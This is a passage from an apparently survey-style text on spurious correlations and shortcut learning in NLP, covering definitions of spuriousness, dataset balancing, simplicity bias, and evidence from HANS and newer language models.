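Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats very different correlations alike. Suppose a dataset contains the sentence "The pizza was amazing", and its reviewers happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" then predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. On a causal view, only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious, because changing that word doesn't change the correct label.

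The formal version of this idea is counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define for a model's predictions. Let X(*z*) be the text as it would have been if some property, such as the food under review, had the value *z*. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to that property if

*f*(X(*z*)) = *f*(X(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*

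Eisenstein uses a toy grammar for short restaurant reviews to show that a word can predict the correct label even though the label doesn't depend on it. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly food and sentiment are correlated. Praise for pizza and criticism of sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while criticism of pizza and praise for sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, these probabilities are 40% and 10%, so a review that mentions pizza is positive 80% of the time. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a review's sentiment.

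The reverse is also possible. Suppose a dataset consists of these four sentences in equal numbers:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive |
| The pizza was disappointing | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Positive |

"Delicious" occurs in one positive and one negative sentence, so on its own it doesn't predict the label. The same is true of every other word in the dataset, which therefore meets Gardner and colleagues' condition perfectly. But replacing "delicious" with "disappointing", or "was" with "wasn't", reverses the sentiment every time. So a word can affect the label without being correlated with it.

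Real reviewers don't use negation in half of their sentences. If they choose the direct wording nine times out of ten, and praise is as common as criticism, then 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, even without any rejection or priming. Eisenstein's grammar meets Gardner and colleagues' condition only if food and sentiment are unrelated, negation is equally common in praise and criticism, and exactly half of the sentences are negated. A larger grammar would need more coincidences. Eisenstein concludes that nearly all words will correlate with labels in ordinary language, so a correlation alone is weak evidence of an artefact.

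Eisenstein thinks the correlations worth removing are those where changing the word would not change the label, because these are the least likely to hold in other datasets. For example, reviewers in one town might prefer sushi, but "delicious" is probably praise in every town. This assumes that word frequencies vary more between datasets than word meanings do.

That assumption seems reasonable for language, but features that don't cause an outcome can still predict it reliably. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested models on 16 prediction tasks using tables of data about health, income and similar subjects. In all 16, models that used every available feature did better on new populations than models limited to features thought to cause the outcome. For example, high blood pressure can be a result of diabetes rather than a cause, but it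 may still help predict diabetes in a new population. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that some of the non-causal features were stable across populations while some of the causal ones were not. This supports checking directly whether a feature is stable instead of inferring it from whether the feature is causal.

Eisenstein's main conclusion is that any useful definition of "spurious" requires knowledge of the task. Counting words can show that an actor's name correlates with good reviews, but someone has to know that the name shouldn't decide whether a review is positive. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious.

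How the data arose also matters. Veitch and colleagues show that counterfactual invariance implies different statistical patterns depending on whether the label shaped the text or the text shaped the label. When a film's rating shapes the review, the predictions of a model that is invariant to genre should be unrelated to genre among films with the same rating. In some cases where the text shapes the label, predictions should instead be unrelated to the property in question across the whole dataset, and a model generally can't satisfy both conditions. SNLI doesn't fit neatly into either case, because its writers wrote sentences to fit a given label, while its checkers chose labels after reading the sentences.

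### Why negation is a puzzle

Negation words in NLI were among the first artefacts to worry researchers, yet neither definition singles them out. In the four pizza sentences, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, and changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein points out that neither definition distinguishes the two words, although many people would say that "delicious" expresses the sentiment and "wasn't" only flips it. He suggests that comparing many tasks might distinguish them, if we prefer each word to be informative about only a few labels.

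A looser definition, that a spurious correlation is not part of what makes the label correct, has the same problem. In the SNLI pair about the man in a red cap, the word "nobody" is part of what makes "Nobody wears a cap" a contradiction, since "Somebody wears a cap" would be an entailment. It makes more sense to call the rule "if the hypothesis contains 'nobody', answer 'contradiction'" spurious than the word, because the rule would give the same answer for a premise about an empty room, where that answer is wrong.

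Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express this difference with two probabilities:

- **Probability of necessity:** the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature, in examples that have both the feature and the label.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither.

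A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a good model should ignore it. Joshi and colleagues conclude that negation, by contrast, is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good model should use it together with the rest of the sentences. One of their pairs has the premise that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis that it "will not grow". Nobody could label the pair without knowing whether "not" is there. They conclude the same about word overlap.

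They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this definition is very strict, because context can change the effect of almost any feature. Taken literally, it makes nearly every word spurious to some degree, which is close to Gardner and colleagues' position. Negation in NLI is also less clearly insufficient than they suggest. Adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis usually turns it into a contradiction, while adding it to a neutral one usually leaves it neutral. If the two kinds of hypothesis are equally common, the probability of sufficiency is roughly one half.

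The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features is still useful for reading breaking tests. Researchers can test an irrelevant feature by changing it and checking that the answer stays the same. For a necessary feature, they have to keep the feature and change something else, and the model may fail because of that other change. Joshi and colleagues found a large effect of this kind with word overlap. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI got only 56.2% of HANS's non-entailed pairs right, but it got 93.6% right on MultiNLI's own non-entailed pairs with over 80% word overlap. HANS also requires a model to handle passives and words like "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI, so low scores on it can make a model seem to rely on overlap more than it does.

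*UNMASK* describes another way to test for reliance on negation: rewriting a sentence to remove the cue without changing the correct label, such as by replacing "is not awake" with "is asleep". If the model then becomes less confident that the pair is a contradiction, it was probably relying on the wording. This test doesn't require deciding whether negation is a legitimate cue in general.

The method also shows that a strong correlation in the data does not always affect a model. In MultiNLI, pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis are strongly linked to contradiction, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern.

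The same method, applied to two sets of film reviews, showed that BERT relied on none of 13 features made up of sentiment words. *UNMASK* explains that these words express what the task measures, whereas negation and overlap in NLI are logically independent of the label. Joshi and colleagues' examples contradict the claim about negation. The result for sentiment words is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so a model that relied entirely on sentiment words could pass the test if an edit replaced "great" with "excellent".

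### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing a dataset until no word predicts the label can't remove all spurious correlations, and would be undesirable even if it could. Such balancing is an obvious remedy if every correlation between a word and a label is spurious.

They give a toy training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the four pairs of words without learning what any word means. It would then call "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good". To prevent this, one would have to balance pairs of words as well, and then longer phrases.

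Serrano and colleagues found that balancing single words can make pairs of words less balanced. They reweighted SNLI's training examples so that 3,866 words would predict the labels less well. If a word is balanced, each of the three labels makes up one third of the examples containing it. The average gap from one third fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points for single words, but rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points for 200 randomly chosen word pairs.

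Balancing ever longer combinations of words eventually leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the "exclusive or" function, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither input predicts the answer alone, but the two together determine it, so balancing the pairs would erase the function. A whole text is also a combination of words, so balancing combinations of that length would remove every link between texts and labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing up to some intermediate length would remove the spurious correlations but keep the useful ones.

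They also argue that people need default assumptions, since speakers leave so much unsaid. The answer to "Who is the president of the US?" depends on the year, and on whether the conversation is about a television series, but a listener who knows neither can still give a sensible answer. People also assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, though some gifts are unwelcome. NLI depends on such assumptions, as in the SNLI pair about the driver leaping from a burning car. A model trained on data without any of the regularities behind these assumptions would have no defaults to use.

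Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, where a default can do harm. They also think a model should sometimes ask for more information or decline to answer. They tested a RoBERTa model on a sentence saying that, to the writer's great surprise, a film had turned out different than expected. The writer could have been delighted or disappointed, but the model labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three explanation methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words.

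These arguments conflict with Gardner and colleagues' position less than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a model understands language, which is easier when no single word gives away the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky focus on what models should learn, and a default is worth learning as long as the model abandons it when the context contradicts it.

*Data Checklist* (2024) describes two checks for a hate-speech dataset in which offensive words carry almost all the information about the label. The first is that offensive words help to identify some hate speech, as they should. The second is that they aren't enough to identify all of it, because real hate speech is often subtler.

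## Why do models learn the cue instead of the intended rule?

Biased data collection explains how a cue comes to predict the label, but not why a model relies on that cue when the intended rule also fits the data. One reason is that relying on the cue adds very little training loss. Another is that networks learn some features more easily than others, though researchers disagree about why.

### What the training data reward

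McCoy and colleagues counted how many examples in MultiNLI's training set support or contradict each of the three HANS rules. The counts for the broader rules include those for the narrower ones.

| Rule | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples | How often the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

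The training set has 392,702 examples, so the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap rule make up less than 0.1% of it. A model that got only those examples wrong would score 99.93%.

Training doesn't maximise accuracy directly. It minimises the average cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Random guessing among three labels gives a loss of 1.10. Suppose a model says "entailment" with probability 0.892 whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Its average loss on the 2,419 examples that the rule covers is then

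−(0.892 ln 0.892 + 0.108 ln 0.108) ≈ 0.34

These examples contribute about 0.002 to the average loss over the whole training set, so replacing the shortcut with a perfect rule for them can't reduce the average loss by more than that.

Many of the exceptions are also weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can handle these with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated. That leaves 128 examples, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" followed by "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

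These numbers explain why the training data does little to discourage the shortcut, but not why models adopt it. The strict rule covers only 0.6% of the training set, so the examples it gets right also have little effect on the average loss. Models probably learn a looser pattern, in which entailment becomes more likely as overlap increases, and HANS tests the extreme case of that pattern.

### Simplicity bias

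When two features predict the label equally well, the data give no reason to use one instead of the other. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied this with artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Each input was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to identify the class. The first number was simple, because a single cut-off separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five bands, so separating them took four cut-offs.

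Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling some of them between examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect. The same happened with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

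Image classifiers behaved the same way. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and every complex feature was always right. The networks scored about 95% on new data, and trying many training settings didn't help. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, which is higher than the simple feature alone allows, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions without learning the complex features.

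Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a small network, but they only conjecture that it holds widely in real data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. The lack of a definition is a serious problem for language. Presumably the presence of "not" is a simple feature and who paid whom is a more complex one, but it is unclear how to count cut-offs for either.

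### Availability and predictivity

A feature can also be easy to use because it is large or repeated. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

They generated inputs from two hidden features. The core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature did so at most 90% of the time. They then made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would sometimes use the shortcut, so they measured only the reliance beyond that:

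shortcut bias = model's reliance on the shortcut − ideal classifier's reliance

When the shortcut's signal was strong enough, networks relied mainly on the shortcut even though it was less accurate. Deeper networks were more biased towards it. Linear models had almost no such bias, but adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived that a very wide network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the strength of the feature's signal and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For predictivities of 90% and 85%, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the less accurate feature has the greater influence once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, not its size.

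Hermann and colleagues trained a network to tell water birds from land birds in photographs where the background often matched the bird. The network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. When the researchers made the background smaller or removed its colour, the network classified more birds correctly against mismatched backgrounds. This is good evidence that availability matters, because the researchers changed the background's availability directly.

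### Spanish code and English prose

Language models also pick up some features of a text more readily than others. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two unnamed categories. One contained computer code with Spanish text and the other English prose, so the model could sort by language or by whether there was code. When tested on Spanish prose and on code with English text, it sorted by language.

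The researchers repeated this with 37 features, such as tone, negation and whether a passage contained a lie. They trained on 663 pairs of features, matching each pair both ways round. They then gave each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted which feature the model would follow. When they left a pair out and predicted its result from the others, they were right 92.4% of the time.

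Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattering agreement with a user's mistakes were among the weakest. This fits the idea of availability, because Spanish is visible in nearly every word, while recognising a lie requires knowing the facts.

However, a feature's strength depends on how it is paired with other features and on the prompt. The model learned mood when choosing between confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones, but learned confidence when the researchers paired confident with sad and hedged with happy. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it.

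These experiments isolate the model's own tendencies, because both features fit the training data perfectly. Sorting by language therefore wasn't a mistake, as nothing in the training data indicated that code was the intended feature. MultiNLI, by contrast, contains a little evidence against word matching.

### Does the loss function favour shortcuts?

A model can rely on a shortcut even when the training data contain a perfect alternative that is just as simple. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this with a linear model in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. One number in each input was the correct label. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger. The other 298 were random noise.

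After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%. It would have scored 100% on both sets if it had used only the correct feature.

Puli and colleagues explain this through the margin, which measures how far an example is on the correct side of the model's decision boundary. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, cross-entropy training tends towards the solution that achieves a given minimum margin with the smallest weights. Because the shortcut is ten times larger than the correct feature, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the correct feature. The shortcut fails on about 100 training examples, but the model can fit those using their random noise, which doesn't help on new examples.

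The shortcut's 10% error rate is close to the overlap rule's 11% error rate on the MultiNLI examples it covers. A model can therefore keep relying on a shortcut with a similar share of exceptions, even when a perfect feature is available. The linear model's bias seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models have almost none. The results probably differ because their inputs contained only the two features, so a model had no separate noise it could use to memorise exceptions.

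Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margins can't be the only cause. They use a standard approximation for very wide networks, in which the remaining error along a feature shrinks over time as

error(*t*) = error(0) × e^(−ηλ*t*)

Here η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the network responds to the feature. In this setting, λ is larger for features shared by many examples. Suppose it is ten times larger for the shortcut than for the intended feature. When the error along the shortcut has fallen to 1% of its original size, the error along the intended feature is still 63% of its original size.

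The shortcut can keep its advantage after training ends. In one simple case that Lim and colleagues analyse, a feature's final weight is π/(π + σ²), where π is the share of examples in the feature's group and σ² is the variation within groups. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data and σ² is 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.50. If σ² is 0.001, both weights are close to 1. Lim and colleagues also show that a shortcut can still dominate when the loss function limits the margin.

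### Data or architecture?

McCoy and colleagues trained their models on the same MultiNLI data, so the differences in the models' HANS scores suggest that architecture matters too. SPINN, which uses a sentence's grammatical structure, got 6% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right, compared with 2% for both ESIM and Decomposable Attention. On non-entailed constituent pairs, it got 11% right, compared with 1% for ESIM and 3% for Decomposable Attention. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI contains some evidence against the shortcuts and that SPINN's architecture helped it use that evidence.

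SPINN's advantage doesn't seem to be pure luck. When McCoy and colleagues retrained the models with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into one label, SPINN scored 14% and 11%, and the other two models scored between 0% and 3%.

But this advantage is small and exaggerates what SPINN had learned. In one of its best results, SPINN correctly rejected 20% of inferences from two statements joined by "or" to one of them alone. It also wrongly rejected 11% of inferences from statements joined by "and", where each statement does follow. It was therefore only nine percentage points more likely to reject an invalid inference than a valid one. The researchers also helped SPINN by supplying the grammatical tree for every sentence.

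The evidence that the data matter is stronger. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, even though an earlier study had found it good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think BERT probably kept this ability after fine-tuning on MultiNLI but didn't learn from that dataset that the ability was relevant to inference. The success of extra training on HANS-like examples supports this explanation for every model except Decomposable Attention.

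### What pre-training adds

Pre-training makes grammatical information available before a model sees any NLI data, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, explain this by how easily a feature can be extracted from the pre-trained model's internal activations and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for using it. A feature that is harder to extract needs more evidence. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar bias when models learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

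In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) used HANS to measure the benefit of pre-training. They fine-tuned each model on MultiNLI for up to 20 passes through the data. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS.

| Model | MultiNLI (%) | HANS, all pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 |
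| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

If RoBERTa-large got every entailed pair right, its score means it got about 54% of the non-entailed pairs right. That is far better than the models from 2017 did, but an error rate of about 46% is still high.

Tu and colleagues found that the improvement depends on the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. When they removed non-entailed examples from MultiNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap, accuracy on HANS fell steadily. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pre-trained models did no better than chance. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, the models must also have been learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

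Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailed examples with complete word overlap, while McCoy and colleagues count 261, presumably because the two teams matched words differently. Even 727 is under 0.2% of the training set.

An experiment on paraphrases shows how much a few training examples can matter. Tu and colleagues trained BERT on several datasets at once, including about 364,000 question pairs from Quora. They then tested it on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. Removing 228 Quora pairs with the same words but different meanings from the training data reduced accuracy on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs reduced it only to 44.3%.

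Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when MultiNLI accuracy levels off therefore produces a model that relies more on the shortcut than one trained for longer.

Pre-training doesn't help equally with every shortcut. On PAWS, pre-trained BERT-base scored 36.1%, below the 40.6% it scored without pre-training. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS, and models needed far more examples to learn them. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on each test, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples.

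*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models exploit spurious features because training minimises average error, and that larger models don't easily solve this. Tu and colleagues' results support only part of that claim, because larger models and more pre-training helped on HANS as long as the training data contained enough counterexamples.

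### Where the explanations disagree

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine the roles of data and simplicity in one formula. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels:

total cost = *L* + *N* × *D*

*L* is the number of bits needed to describe the model's rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. A shortcut has a smaller *L* but a larger *D* than the intended rule. The intended rule therefore needs fewer total bits, *L* + *ND*, only when there are enough training examples to offset its larger *L*.

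Going by MultiNLI's counts, using the overlap rule instead of a perfect one takes roughly 1,200 extra bits, or 150 bytes, over the whole training set. If a second shortcut handles the negated premises, the figure falls to about 710 bits. On this account, learning the relevant grammar is worthwhile only if it takes fewer bits than that. A pre-trained model has already learned much of the grammar, so it needs fewer extra bits, which would explain why it can learn from so few counterexamples. The estimate ignores the looser link between overlap and entailment, and real networks don't compress data perfectly.

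The theory could be tested on NLI. If the dataset doubles in size while the share of counterexamples stays the same, the saving from the intended rule also doubles, so models should eventually switch to it. An explanation based only on average loss predicts no such switch, because the average doesn't depend on the dataset's size. Marty and colleagues found such a switch in networks that classified coloured digits, but images of digits are very different from sentences. Their theory also predicts that still more data can lead a model to adopt complex cues that are unreliable elsewhere.

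Studies also disagree about the role of margins. Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on cues to training's tendency to maximise the margin, but Shah and colleagues' networks did not use features that would have given them a larger one. Puli and colleagues' proof is for linear models, while Shah and colleagues studied nonlinear networks. One way to test the margin explanation for NLI would be to fine-tune BERT on unchanged MultiNLI data with a loss function that keeps margins even. If BERT then did much better on HANS, margins would be an important cause. If it didn't, differences in how quickly networks learn features would be a more likely cause.

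Researchers could also check whether a model memorises the counterexamples or learns from them. Puli and colleagues' linear model used noise to fit its exceptions, so it did badly on new ones. BERT's accuracy on unseen MultiNLI pairs with high word overlap and no entailment kept rising until about the tenth pass through the training data, so it was learning something general. Tu and colleagues leave open why pre-trained models don't just memorise such rare examples. Any of these comparisons would need many training runs, because BERT's results on HANS vary widely between runs.

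## Do present-day language models still rely on such cues?

Language models released in 2025 and 2026 still respond to cues that shouldn't affect their answers, though these are often not the cues that misled BERT. But many studies test small models, or larger ones with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and few cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### What changes when users prompt a model

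When researchers fine-tune BERT on MultiNLI, it learns the task from that dataset alone, along with any artefacts that predict the labels. People who use a large language model usually skip fine-tuning and describe the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, so the habits of one dataset's writers have less influence. Regularities in the model's pre-training text matter more, as do those in its instruction data, the sample requests and responses developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

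On *SEA-NLI*, the two models tested had F1 scores between 77% and 88% when given both sentences, but did worse than guessing when given only the hypothesis, as expected if they had no chance to learn the dataset's artefacts. Models may have had that chance with older benchmarks, which have been online for years and may be part of the pre-training text.

Pre-training can also supply cues unrelated to any benchmark. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes one in models of that time. The researchers first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, without a premise. They then paired the hypothesis with a random premise that did not entail it. The models wrongly answered "entailment" more often when they had judged the hypothesis true. A model with this bias might accept that "Paris is in France" follows from a sentence about a football match.

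### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Models can also link grammatical patterns to subject areas. Adam Zewe, writing for MIT News, describes a 2025 study of this by Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. If many questions about countries have this pattern, a model may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

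The researchers call such a sequence of word types a syntactic template. They built a synthetic training set from pairs of related names, such as Paris and France, and gave each subject area its own template. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open family of language models, and tested whether the models could supply the second name in each pair. Some test sentences used the template from the pair's own subject area, and others used one from a different area.

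The researchers also changed the wording within each template. One version used synonyms, another used words with opposite meanings, such as "common ignorance" for "common knowledge", and a third used random words, as in "Common Jell-O orbits that". A fourth kept the meaning but changed the grammar. The table shows percentage accuracy with the subject's own template, then with another subject's. The results are for OLMo-2 models without instruction training, but the instruction-trained versions led to the same conclusions.

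| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 91 → 35 | 92 → 47 | 94 → 37 |
| Synonyms | 92 → 35 | 92 → 44 | 92 → 42 |
| Opposite meanings | 91 → 38 | 91 → 45 | 92 → 43 |
| Random words | 14 → 18 | 28 → 28 | 7 → 9 |
| Different grammar | 47 → 42 | 60 → 55 | 81 → 55 |

In the first three rows, switching to another subject's template lowered scores by 51 percentage points on average, while reversing the meaning of the words lowered them by almost nothing. However, the models gave the expected answer to at most 28% of the random-word sentences, so the behaviour in the "France" example is possible but was not typical of these models.

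The synthetic sentences also give the models little information besides the template. Many say only that one thing has "a fundamental association" with another, without naming the relation. In one case, a model answered "England" when the expected partner for "United Kingdom" was "London". This is hardly a mistake, since only the template indicated which partner to give. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to rely on templates, but not that they prefer templates to a clear question.

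The researchers next tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. One task was to judge the sentiment of short messages. When the researchers replaced template words with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with templates that counted as belonging to the task and 36% with the others. GPT-4o mini fell from 100% to 44%, and OLMo-2-7B from 85% to 48%. On a task based on SNLI, GPT-4o lost 12 to 23 points, depending on the wording, but Llama 4 Maverick lost at most 4.

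Part of these gaps comes from the method, which counted a template as belonging to the task if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A prompt that worked once will probably work again after a small change, regardless of why it worked. The researchers call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on this data. They didn't test models that reason at length. They found that the same effect could weaken some models' refusals of harmful requests.

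### Language inference after BERT

The large models of 2023 still had difficulty with HANS, the test BERT mostly failed where word matching gave the wrong answer. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) gave ten models eight worked examples from MultiNLI and tested them on 600 pairs from HANS. In some prompts, the examples also included a short written analysis of each sentence's grammar. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

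| Model | Entailed | Not entailed | Entailed, with analysis | Not entailed, with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 82 | 99 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 100 | 46 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 | 98 | 51 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

GPT-4 got 64% of the non-entailed pairs right, far more than BERT, but it still leaned towards "entailment". Writing out an analysis lowered accuracy on these pairs for eight of the ten models, and it seems to have led GPT-3 to answer "entailment" for nearly every pair. These results are dated, because the models were imitating short analyses from a prompt, whereas developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. There appear to be no published HANS results for the leading models of 2026.

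*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* provides the closest recent evidence. It tested eight language models on 368 new, human-checked NLI pairs, some imitating MultiNLI's style and others avoiding its cues. All eight models showed the same shortcut pattern. The models can't have memorised these pairs, so the pattern doesn't depend on having seen the test before.

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, mostly did better at inferences from metaphors when the two sentences shared more of their wording. This is weak evidence that the models use word overlap as a shortcut, because the study measured overlap by the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. That number also rises with sentence length, and longer sentences may be harder.

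### Replacing the premise with a picture

In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid text-based shortcuts by using an image generator, DALL-E 3, to turn the premise into a picture. In one version of the method, GPT-4o then used the picture to choose a label for each hypothesis. In the other, an older model called BLIP measured how well each hypothesis matched the picture. The best match was labelled entailment, the worst contradiction and the middle one neutral.

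They compared both versions with a fine-tuned RoBERTa model on samples of SNLI's Easy and Hard examples. They also replaced every premise with "Something is happening" to measure how much each method relied on the hypothesis. A method can then recover the original label only from the hypothesis, so doing better on Easy than on Hard examples indicates hypothesis-side bias. All values in the table are percentages.

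| Method | Easy | Hard | Easy, empty premise | Hard, empty premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, text | 98.9 | 83.1 | 51.4 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o, text | 96.3 | 85.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, picture | 90.6 | 74.7 | 45.5 | 37.0 |
| BLIP, picture | 70.3 | 69.1 | 42.0 | 29.8 |

By this measure, RoBERTa's bias was 23.3 points, compared with 8.5 for GPT-4o with pictures and 12.2 for BLIP. But RoBERTa had trained on NLI data and the picture methods had not, so their lower bias could come from the pictures or from the lack of fine-tuning. The study didn't test GPT-4o on text with the empty premise, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Both picture methods also labelled most of the empty-premise examples as contradictions, which makes the effect of any cue harder to detect.

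With the real premises, GPT-4o with pictures scored 15.9 points lower on Hard than on Easy, almost the same drop as RoBERTa's. Most of the drop was on neutral pairs, where its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 42.8%. A sentence can mention men standing by the water without specifying whether it is a lake, but a picture has to show a particular kind of water.

Pictures helped models avoid errors caused by word overlap. A model that matches runs of words would conclude from "The girl who greets the dog laughs" that the dog laughs. GPT-4o with pictures got 85% of 200 such sentence pairs right, while RoBERTa got 65.5% and BLIP 56%.

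GPT-4o with text alone was the most accurate method on Hard examples, and its accuracy fell by 10.7 points, less than RoBERTa's did. Each sample had fewer than 300 hypotheses, so that difference could be due to chance.

### Answering without the question

The multiple-choice version of a hypothesis-only test gives a model the answer options without the question. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models beat a simple baseline on this test in 11 of 12 settings. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that newer models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also beat random guessing from the options alone. Much longer reasoning did not significantly raise their accuracy.

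When a model answers a multiple-choice item correctly from the options alone, the item is a poor test of whatever the question asks. The model isn't necessarily using an artefact. If three options are false statements and one is true, knowing the facts is enough. The model may also still use the question when it has one. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, detects such items by giving only the options to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro and combining their results by majority vote.

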